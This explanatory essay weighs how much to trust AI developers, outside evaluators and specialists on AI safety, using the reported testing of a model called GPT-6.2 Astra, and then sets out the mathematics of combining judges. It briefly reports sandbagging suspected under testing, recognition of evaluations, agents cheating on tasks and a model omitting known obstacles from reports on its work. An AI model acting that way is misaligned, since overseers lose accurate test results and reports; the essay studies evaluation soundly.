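# How much weight to give experts and developers on AI safety questions when their competence is uncertain

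## Who judges the safety of an AI system, and on which questions

Somebody has to judge how much harm a powerful AI model could do, both before a company releases it and for as long as people use it. The companies that build such models test them, and outside organisations test them again, mostly with the companies' permission. Virologists, computer security specialists and other experts on particular dangers say what the results would mean outside a laboratory. These judges often disagree, and the model is usually so new that none of them has a record of being right about it. Statistics, forecasting and risk analysis offer ways of deciding how much to believe each judge, but somebody first has to specify what the judges are judging.

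OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a document of test results, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In it, the company rated the model "Critical" for computer security, the top of its own risk scale, and "High", one level down, for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, compares these ratings with the conflicting findings of outsiders. On biology, Sequitur Research measured large improvements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found gains on some tests and losses on others, and two specialists in pandemic science thought the model was weak at imagining threats. On computer security, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed the model at the frontier, while another tester, Irregular, saw no improvement over the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

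The groups that tested GPT-6.2's biology capabilities may all be right, even where they seem to disagree, because their tests measure different things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several of these tests. Sequitur had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a job of several weeks, with no human steering once a run had begun. The pandemic specialists gave a version without safeguards short, open-ended prompts, like those an untrained attacker might write, to see whether it would produce new ideas for threats. A model could easily get better at carrying out long experiments while remaining poor at coming up with new threats.

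thezvi prefers another explanation: the model sensed that it was under test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI did report more signs than before that the model recognises evaluations, so this is hard to exclude. It sits awkwardly with Sequitur's large gains, though, unless the holding back was selective. The computer security results also fit together better than they first appear to. In AISI's hardest test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the older GPT-6 Astra had also solved every run it finished, only more slowly and at greater cost. An evaluator who counted successes alone might well see no change.

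### Developers, external evaluators and domain specialists

The developer has the most information about its system. Its staff know what went into training, can test every intermediate version, and can watch the model at work inside the company for weeks before anyone else uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. No outsider could have made that forecast without the company's records. The developer also knows its own plans, which matters for questions about future conduct.

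An external evaluator is an organisation outside the company that runs its own tests or checks the company's. It can see how models from across the industry perform on the same test, which a developer usually cannot. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covers 54 models on its test of safeguards against biological misuse, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. An evaluator also uses methods that the developer did not choose. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that outsiders may find problems that internal teams miss. It also takes the position, which favours its members, that outside assessment cannot replace internal work.

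Domain specialists know the settings where harm would happen, such as where unskilled people go wrong in laboratory work or how companies really run their networks. Sometimes they have facts that nobody else has. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they had not yet shared publicly, so that the model had to predict outcomes it could not have read about. But specialists often lack experience with AI models. A virologist who gets a poor answer may be unable to tell whether the model or the prompt was weak.

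One organisation can fill two of these roles. SecureBio, for example, is an external evaluator, and its virologists also questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand.

### Five questions in place of one

"Is it safe?" combines at least five questions, and a judge with excellent evidence on one may have none on another.

To find out what a model can do, evaluators remove its safeguards and try hard to get results. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without planting any route into it, and switched off the models' protections against misuse for hacking. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI warns that these results do not describe the model the public uses. The same caution applies to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing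 Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the baseline for human experts is 21.6%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of that score, so it measures what the model knows, whether or not a user could get the model to reveal it.

One safety question is what a model tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to deceive its users and never do so, or it may cut corners that nobody asked it to cut. Gray Swan counts how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Both findings can be true, since cheating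 on a task and failing to report a difficulty are different behaviours. But staged tests of behaviour become less useful as a model gets better at recognising them, and GPT-6.2 Astra does seem to be better at it. Records of ordinary use therefore matter more, and only the developer has them before release.

**Do the safeguards hold?** Firms that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and in one of its tests SecureBio asks a model to help evade that screening. OpenAI protects its models in two layers: the model's own training to refuse, and separate classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused 100%.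 Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused every request throughout, so a member of the public testing the finished product would not have found the problem. The gap still mattered because attackers can sometimes get past a classifier, and a company may switch it off for customers it trusts.

The chance of breaking a safeguard also depends on how many times an attacker tries. Gray Swan estimates a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's protections against chemical misuse in one attempt. If an attacker made fifty attempts, a number chosen for illustration, and each had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be $1 - 0.986^{50}$, or about one half. Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

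**Would the capability cause harm in the world?** Zero Energy was a simulation. Whether a similar attack would ruin a real firm depends on how well the firm maintains its systems, who monitors them, and how many criminals would attempt it. After AISI's test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that such a model could compromise some British businesses' networks, and told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That judgement required knowledge of real networks, which no test of the model could have provided. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar doubt in biology, where tests of pathogen knowledge may measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know what score on the Sequitur test should cause concern.

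**Will the company keep its promises?** Many safety claims rest on what the developer says it will do: restrict access, watch for misuse, stop if something goes wrong. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said that at launch it would offer reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a small group of separately approved users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, a trade-press report, suggests wider access, saying that two weeks after restricting its strongest cyber model to vetted teams, the company had put comparable capabilities on open sale. The two accounts are compatible if the model on sale has the capability but refuses to use it for attacks, in which case the question is how well its safeguards work. At present, only OpenAI can see whether it has kept the list of approved users short. Outsiders may soon see more, because the White House has given the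 leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The table below shows roughly who has direct evidence on which questions. An embedded evaluator, in the last row, is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff.

| Question | Developer | External evaluator | Domain specialist |
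|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Direct, on every version | Direct, on the versions and dates that the company allows | Direct within the specialism, if given the model to try |
| What does it tend to do unprompted? | Direct, from internal use as well as tests | Partial: staged tests, then public use after release | Little |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Direct: knows the design and sees attempted misuse | Direct: attacks them | Partial: can tell whether an answer that slips through is dangerous |
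| Would the capability cause harm in the world? | Indirect | Indirect, unless it employs specialists | The closest to direct, though from past cases |
| Will the company keep its promises? | Direct, about its own intentions | Past conduct only, unless embedded | None |

No column in the table is strong on every question. The developer's comes closest. It is strongest on the question about promises, which is also where an outsider has most reason to be careful.

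### Competence, weight, calibration and informativeness

A judge can have evidence and still misread it. *Competence* is how reliably a judge gets one kind of question right, so it makes sense to ask how competent someone is only about a particular kind of question. A garage mechanic may be right about brakes almost every time but no better than the customer at predicting what the car will sell for in five years.

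*Weight* is how far one judge's answer moves the combined answer. People often give unequal weights without using numbers, as when a diner cancels a booking because one friend disliked the restaurant but would have kept it if another friend had complained.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone can be worthless. If it rains in a town on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

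*Informativeness* is how narrow a judge's stated ranges are. A courier who promises a parcel between two and four o'clock is more informative than one who promises it this week, but the narrower promise is useful only if the parcels arrive between two and four.

AISI's work on Zero Energy shows that an organisation can measure a model's performance accurately and still misjudge what models will soon be able to do. The institute built and ran the test, and nobody has given a reason to doubt its count of 12 successes. But it had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. One missed forecast is weak evidence about AISI's forecasting in general, and it is no evidence against its measurements.

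### Competence as a profile

If competence varies by question, a single grade per judge hides which questions each judge answers well. Let $c_{jq}$ be the probability that judge $j$ answers a question of kind $q$ correctly. In an invented example, an evaluator is right 90% of the time about capability and 50% of the time about harm in the world, while a specialist is right 60% and 80% of the time. Both average 70%, so weighting them by their averages would treat them equally on both questions, even though the evaluator should get more weight on capability and the specialist more on harm.

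Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, makes a related argument about safety engineers, the people who analyse how machines such as robots and cars might hurt someone. He describes a professional's competence as a list of five separate quantities,

$$\mathbf{C} = \langle D, S, E, C, J \rangle.$$

$D$ is domain knowledge, meaning the physics of the system and how failures spread through it. $S$ is command of the safety standards and approval procedures. $E$ is operational experience of how systems fail in practice rather than in theory. The plain $C$ inside the brackets is contextual understanding, or knowing that the same fault matters more in some settings than in others. $J$ is judgement, meaning risk estimates corrected by repeated experience of outcomes. A compliance specialist may know a standard by heart (high $S$) but miss a new kind of failure (low $D$). An academic may know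 the theory but have rarely seen a system fail in use.

According to Siddique, no single professional leads on all five dimensions, except a few who have held several jobs over long careers, and organisations cannot count on finding them. He recommends a team whose members cover each other's gaps. He draws the team's competence as the outer edge of its members' profiles, which gives it the best member's level on each dimension. This is optimistic, because a team performs at that level only if it solves the main problem of knowing whom to listen to on each point.

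Siddique proposes the five dimensions but does not score any engineers on them or show that five is the right number. He writes about physical machines, not chatbots or coding agents, and says the figures in his later calculations, about how AI assistance narrows an engineer's thinking, are illustrative. His dimensions are kinds of knowledge and do not match the five safety questions one to one. For example, judging harm in the world draws heavily on $E$ and $C$, while judging whether a model can break into a network needs a good deal of $D$ and very little $S$.

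He gives three reasons why such competence is hard to measure. The right answer can depend on the setting: an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of somebody with dementia. Nobody can check before release that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm. And experienced engineers will draw different diagrams of how the same system could fail, without any of them being wrong. These problems are serious for questions about the harm an AI model could do in the world, but they hardly affect a test of whether the model can get into a network, since it either got in or did not.

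### Narrow questions and their price

Even five questions may be too few. To answer "Would this capability cause harm?", a specialist still has to imagine an attacker, a target, a plan and its consequences, then combine them into one number. People who build numerical models of AI cyber risk have tried splitting the question much further. For example, they ask how likely a certain kind of attacker is to complete one step of an attack on a specific target with a given model's help. Experts in their workshops have told them that narrower questions are easier to reason about, and the modellers have found it much easier to bring a group to agreement on such questions.

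Part of the reason seems to be that broad questions hide differences of interpretation. Two specialists who give different figures for the yearly damage from a new model may disagree about the model, or one may be picturing a lone criminal and the other a state agency. With a narrow question, the organiser can specify the scenario beforehand so that any remaining disagreement is about the answer, although experts in these workshops still often interpret the same narrow step differently. Unlike a single total, narrow answers also show where the risk comes from, which helps people choose which safeguard to strengthen.

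Experts' narrow answers have to be combined, and the model that combines them can be wrong even when every answer is right. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts give each an 80% chance of success (invented numbers). If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability $0.8^5$, about 33%. The same answers imply 80% if one underlying skill determines whether an attacker succeeds at all five steps or fails at all five. Risk models of this kind commonly assume independence, but a profitable attack attracts imitators, and heavy losses push defenders to improve. A modeller can add such links, but each requires a further estimate from the same experts.

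Critics of splitting a question into narrower ones would rather show specialists everything known about a new model and ask directly about the outcome. This has some merit, because when each expert fills in the scenario for themselves, the group's average reflects many assumptions that no modeller thought to write down. The modellers admit that they have no good reply. The studies they can cite in favour of splitting date from 1988 to 1996 and may not apply to AI. They would like to put broad and narrow questions to the same experts and compare the answers, but have lacked the time and the money to pay them. On present evidence, narrow questions make disagreement easier to understand, but it is unknown whether they make the final estimate more accurate.

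### Skill, access and interest

A judge's answer can be doubtful because the judge lacks skill, lacks access to the model or has a conflict of interest. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate matters in considering which organisations should design safety tests, and the separation is just as useful for deciding whom to believe.

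A judge lacks skill if they have access to the evidence but gather it badly or misread it. Insiders make these mistakes too. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected its published results for GPT-6 Astra on a set of health questions because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. A judge's skills can also become inadequate when models outgrow the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluator METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

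A competent assessor may still lack access to the relevant evidence. SecureBio had under three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the configurations changed partway through. It received the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. An assessor who only reviews documents has even less access. As the Frontier Model Forum itself points out, documents describe how a company intended its protections to work, and the protections in operation may differ.

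A judge has an interest in a safety question if they gain from a particular answer. Developers plainly have such an interest, and Thurnherr and colleagues add that external evaluators may too, if they depend on repeat business from the companies they assess. They also observe that private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed for good tests, so the people with the most skill and access are often those with the most at stake.

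The remedy depends on whether a judge lacks access, lacks skill or has an interest in the answer. More access does not help a judge who cannot interpret what they see. Testing a judge on questions with known answers will expose poor skill but reveals little about interest, since a company can answer every test question honestly and still lean towards the convenient answer when a launch depends on it. The reason for doubting a judge can also change from question to question. OpenAI has the knowledge and ability to say whether it will restrict access to its strongest model, so any doubt about its answer concerns its interest. The doubt about the two pandemic specialists' verdict comes from how they tested the model. Their knowledge of biology is hardly in question, but OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, so their verdict covers what an unskilled attacker might get out of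 the model and does not cover what a skilled one could.

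## Calculating weights when competence is known

Suppose for now that every judge has seen the evidence, none gains from a particular answer, and each has a record showing how often they are right on questions of this kind. No panel judging a new AI model meets these conditions, but the ideal case has an exact solution, and most practical methods start from it.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Three judges have to say whether a model is safe to release. One is right 90% of the time and says "safe". The other two are each right 60% of the time and say "unsafe". (These numbers are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.) A simple majority vote would give "unsafe".

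To find out what the three verdicts are worth together, start from even odds, so that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally probable before anyone speaks. A judge with competence $p$ says "safe" with probability $p$ if the model is safe, and with probability $1-p$ if it is unsafe. The verdict is therefore $p/(1-p)$ times as probable if the model is safe, and this number is its *likelihood ratio*. For the strong judge's "safe" it is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. For a weaker judge's "unsafe" it is $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$, since that verdict is less probable if the model is safe. If the judges make their errors independently, the ratios multiply:

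$$1 \times 9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 4.$$

Odds of four to one are a probability of 80% that the model is safe, so the majority is probably wrong.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a vote. Let $x_j$ be $+1$ if judge $j$ says "safe" and $-1$ if they say "unsafe". The log-odds of "safe", meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by one minus that probability, are then

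$$\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

The strong judge has a weight of 2.197 and the weaker ones have 0.405 each, so six weaker judges would all have to agree to outvote the strong one. Nitzan and Paroush published this log-odds rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman worked out many of its consequences in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

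The weighted vote is right at least as often as any other way of combining the verdicts. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, which the same three judges can illustrate. Their split has two possible explanations. Either the strong judge is right and the others are wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$, or the reverse is true, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. Any decision will be correct under one explanation and wrong under the other, so the best policy is to choose the more probable one. The weighted vote does that for every possible split.

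Weak judges can still improve on strong ones. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best two, deciding alone, is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right only 87.7% of the time, but the weighted vote reaches 92.7%. In effect the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. (Anyone checking the paper's weights should know that it labels them as natural logarithms but prints base-10 values. The base makes no difference to the decisions.)

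In that example, giving each strong member 26% of the vote and each weak member 16% would produce the same decisions as giving them 47% and 2%. Rough weights are therefore often good enough for choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", but calculating a probability such as the 80% above requires accurate ones.

A panel member's weight depends only on their own competence, but their influence also depends on the competence of the other members. If three members have competences of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the third outweighs the other two combined and always decides the outcome. If the first member improves to 0.65, the third member's weight stays the same, but any two members can now outvote the remaining one, so simple majority becomes the best rule.

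Prior beliefs do not change the weights either. They enter the sum as a separate term, $\ln(p_0/(1-p_0))$, where $p_0$ is the probability of "safe" before anyone gives a verdict. If most models of this kind had turned out unsafe, so that $p_0$ was 20%, the same three verdicts would raise the probability of "safe" only to 50%.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

When all judges are equally competent, the log-odds rule gives them equal weights and becomes an ordinary majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this case in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that the judges vote independently, that each is right with the same probability $p$, and that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, that chance falls towards zero, and if $p$ is exactly one half, it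 stays the same.

The improvement can be slow. A majority of three people with competence 0.6 is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and it takes about forty of them to match one person with competence 0.9. Berend and Kontorovich extend the theorem to unequal judges using the log-odds weights. They show that the chance of a wrong decision is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where

$$\Phi = \sum_j \left(p_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w_j .$$

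A judge who is right with probability 0.9 adds 0.88 to $\Phi$, and one who is right with probability 0.6 adds 0.04, so recruiting one very good judge can help more than recruiting many slightly useful ones. However, the bound is loose for small panels. For Shapley and Grofman's five people, it guarantees only that the error rate is below about 39%, while the actual rate is 7.3%.

### Two kinds of error

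So far each judge has had a single competence, which assumes that they recognise safe and unsafe systems equally well. This is rarely true of safety testers. An evaluator who calls a safeguard broken only after breaking it seldom raises a false alarm but, with a few weeks of access, may miss many real weaknesses. A reviewer who objects to anything doubtful misses fewer weaknesses but raises more false alarms.

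Let $m$ be the probability that a judge misses a danger, saying "safe" of an unsafe system, and let $f$ be the probability of a false alarm, saying "unsafe" of a safe one. The likelihood ratio of each verdict is its probability if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe:

$$\text{LR}(\text{"safe"}) = \frac{1-f}{m}, \qquad \text{LR}(\text{"unsafe"}) = \frac{f}{1-m}.$$

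Suppose the evaluator misses 70% of dangers ($m = 0.70$) and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe systems ($f = 0.05$). A "safe" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.70$, about 1.36, which moves even odds to a 58% chance that the system is safe. An "unsafe" verdict has a ratio of $0.05/0.30$, or one sixth, which moves even odds to a 14% chance. The first verdict shifts the log-odds by 0.31 and the second by 1.79, so the two verdicts should get different weights. If $m$ and $f$ are equal, the formulas reduce to the earlier rule.

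Medicine uses the same calculation. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* recommends likelihood ratios because they don't depend on how common the disease is. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2016), in *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?*, give the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as an example of unequal errors, because such tests are typically more reliable for patients who have the disease than for those who don't.

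The conclusion of the Condorcet jury theorem can also fail when errors are unequal. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan cite a result that larger groups usually do worse in this setting, even if members' average competence is above one half. The evaluator above has an average competence of 62.5%, but a majority of three such evaluators is right only 60.4% of the time, because a majority will usually miss a danger. By the likelihood ratios, one "unsafe" verdict outweighs two "safe" ones, so the group should reject the system if any evaluator calls it unsafe. It will then be right about 75.7% of the time.

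Combining verdicts still wastes information, as engineers found when they applied these formulas to surveillance sensors reporting to a central station. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) compares two ways of using four sensors, each of which detects 95% of real signals and gives false alarms 5% of the time. If the sensors send only yes or no, the station can detect 99.95% of signals with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If they send their raw measurements, it can detect slightly more signals with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A "yes" does not distinguish a near-certain detection from a marginal one, and neither does a safety judge's verdict, which is a reason to ask judges for probabilities.

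### Averaging probabilities

There are two common ways to average probabilities. The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the judges' probabilities, and the *logarithmic pool* takes a weighted average of their log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_j v_j p_j, \qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = \sum_j v_j \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

Here the weights $v_j$ add up to one. They are shares of influence, unlike the log-odds weights above, which can add up to anything.

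The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling makes little difference when the probabilities are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) has an example in which three models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 35% and the logarithmic pool about 31%. The gap is much larger when one forecast is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) uses the pair 0.001 and 0.5, for which the logarithmic pool gives about 0.03 and the linear pool about 0.25.

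Suppose those two numbers are estimates of the chance that a model will cause a serious accident. If the first judge lowers their estimate to one in 100,000, the linear pool hardly changes, while the logarithmic pool falls to about 0.3%. That drop is reasonable if the judge is right to be so confident, but dangerous if they are overconfident. If any judge gives a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, whatever the others think.

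The linear pool suits judges who rely on incompatible assumptions. If either the first judge's model of the world or the second's is right, with equal probability, the overall probability is the average of the two judges' probabilities, or 25%. The logarithmic pool suits judges who have studied the same evidence and interpreted it differently. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend it partly because new evidence has the same effect whether the judges take it into account before or after pooling.

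The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose the two judges, who put the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.001 and 0.5, learn of a near-accident that is ten times as probable if it is. They get 77% if they pool linearly and then update, but 46% if they update before pooling, so somebody who controls when the news comes out could change the group's answer. The logarithmic pool gives 24% in either order.

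Dietrich and List accept linear pooling as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but doubt that it makes the best use of evidence. One practical advantage of linear pooling is that the group's probability for an event depends only on the probabilities members assign to that event, so nobody can change it by adding other items to the agenda. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), no method has this advantage while also treating new evidence as the logarithmic pool does and preserving the opinion of a unanimous group. In *Opinion Pooling* (2025), Elkin and Pettigrew likewise conclude that no single method works for every occasion.

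Dietrich and List also point out a problem with giving judges different weights in different areas of expertise. Suppose an evaluator gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to no harm, minor harm and serious harm, and a specialist gives 20%, 30% and 50%. Someone who trusts only the specialist about no harm and only the evaluator about serious harm gets 20% and 10% for those outcomes. Both judges give minor harm 30%, so the three probabilities add up to 60% instead of 100%. Weights can differ between separate questions, but a linear pool should use the same weights for every possible answer to one question.

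### Extremizing

Averaging can also understate the evidence when judges agree. If three judges each put the chance that a model is safe at 80%, both pools give 80%. But if the judges began at even odds and each found a different piece of evidence, each piece has a likelihood ratio of 4, and together they give odds of $4^3 = 64$ to one, or 98.5%. The log-odds rule gives this higher figure because it adds up the evidence, while the logarithmic pool averages it.

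*Extremizing* means pushing an average further from 50% to make up for this. One formula replaces the average $p$ with

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a},$$

where a larger $a$ gives a stronger push. With $a = 1$ the answer stays at 80%, and with $a = 2$ it becomes 94%. For these three judges $a = 3$ would be correct if their evidence were entirely separate, and $a = 1$ if they had all read the same test report and understood it in the same way. Real panels are usually somewhere between, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the right amount of extremizing shrinks as judges share more information.

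*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) offers some support for slightly extremizing an average forecast, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. In its mathematical model, if some forecasters have more information than others, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a certain kind of average than to worsen it. The argument does not justify extremizing by a large amount.

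For rare dangers, pushing the average forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose everyone begins with a 1% chance of a serious accident, and two judges with separate evidence each arrive at 10%. Extremizing their average with $a = 2$ would reduce it to 1.2%. But each judge's evidence has multiplied the odds by 11, and applying both pieces to the original 1% gives 55%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore argues that any method of combining forecasts should include the prior probability. When the judges' evidence is separate, the correct method is to add each judge's change in log-odds to the prior log-odds.

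### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that the judges are answering the same fixed question. The pandemic specialists and Sequitur answered different questions when they tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would treat two compatible findings as a disagreement, and the result would not be the probability of any specific claim. The question can also change during a test, as it did when OpenAI sent SecureBio a new version of the model partway through. If there are more than two possible answers, Shapley and Grofman suggest a series of two-way choices, but warn that the procedure can affect the chance of getting the right result.

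Honest reporting matters as much as competence. Suppose a developer would call 98% of safe systems "safe", but also 90% of unsafe ones, because it wants to launch. Its "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, which makes it almost worthless as evidence, however skilled the staff. Outsiders who believed the developer called only 5% of unsafe systems "safe" would use a ratio of 19.6. An "unsafe" verdict would still be informative, because it would multiply the odds of danger by five.

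One remedy is to pay people by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which they expect to score best by stating their true beliefs. That works for a forecaster who cares only about the score, but probably no payment would outweigh a company's interest in a product launch. Scoring also doesn't prevent selective disclosure. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a prosecutor who knows which 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. Full disclosure leads to 30 convictions. If the prosecutor instead groups the 30 guilty defendants with 29 innocent ones chosen at random and truthfully says that 30 of these 59 are guilty, the judge convicts all 59. A developer could similarly mislead by publishing accurate results from carefully chosen tests.

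Independence of errors is harder to check. If the two weaker judges in the first example had relied on the same faulty test, their two verdicts would count as one, and the chance that the model is safe would be 86% instead of 80%. Shapley and Grofman describe another form of dependence, in which one of three judges is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group should do the opposite of what they say, a rule that no set of weights can produce.

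Finally, the formula requires knowing each judge's competence. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that even for sensors, the rates of misses and false alarms are not readily available in practice. Errors in estimating competence matter most at the extremes. The likelihood ratio is 99 for a judge who is right 99% of the time and 999 for one who is right 99.9% of the time. Telling the two apart takes a long test, because the first has a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect score on 100 questions. Using that perfect score as the judge's competence would give them infinite weight, and no number of others could then outvote them. A judge with a competence below 50% gets a negative weight, which, as *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes, amounts to reversing their vote. A competent judge who happened to score below 50% on a short test could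 then have every later warning counted as reassurance.

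## Testing judges on questions with known answers

The log-odds rule is only as good as the competence figures that go into it. One way to get these figures is to ask judges *seed questions*, whose answers the tester knows or soon will know. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed this idea into a complete method called the classical model. Researchers have since used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

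In the classical model, experts usually estimate quantities, such as the number of firms that an attack would hit, rather than giving verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". The model therefore produces each expert's share of influence in a linear pool, not a probability of being right that could go straight into the log-odds rule.

### The classical model step by step

The organiser first chooses about ten seed questions from the judges' own field. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Nobody expected the experts to know the exact number, but they should have been able to give a sensible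 range.

Each judge answers each question with three numbers, chosen so that the judge thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers mark out four intervals. If the judge is calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% in the top one.

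The organiser then counts how many true values fell in each interval. The mismatch between the observed shares $s_k$ and the expected shares $p_k$ is their *relative information*:

$$I(s,p)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated judge would do at least this badly by chance, so a high score is good. The organiser finds it by multiplying the relative information by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of seed questions, and comparing the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

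Suppose two judges answer ten seed questions. Judge A's true values fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 in the four intervals, which gives a calibration score of about 0.68. Judge B's fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a score of about 0.002, because six of the ten true values were outside the range that Judge B was 90% sure of. No judge can score 1 with only ten questions, because that would require fractional counts in the intervals. The best possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. A judge whose ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the middle number, scores only 0.55, because such ranges are probably too wide.

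Next comes informativeness, which measures how far the judge's answer is from spreading the probability evenly over every plausible value. If $r_k$ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval $k$ takes up, the informativeness of one answer is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

Suppose the answers are percentages, so the plausible range is 0 to 100. Judge A typically answers 20, 40 and 60, which gives an informativeness of 0.56. Judge B typically answers 45, 50 and 55, which gives 1.76. For other quantities, the organiser takes the range from the lowest to the highest number anyone gave, extends it if needed to include the true value, and adds 10% at each end. A judge's informativeness therefore depends on the rest of the panel and can't be compared between studies.

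The weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average informativeness, except that judges whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Relative information | 0.075 | 0.751 |
| Multiplied by $2N = 20$ | 1.50 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 0.56 | 1.76 |
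| Product | 0.38 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight without a cut-off | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Share of the weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

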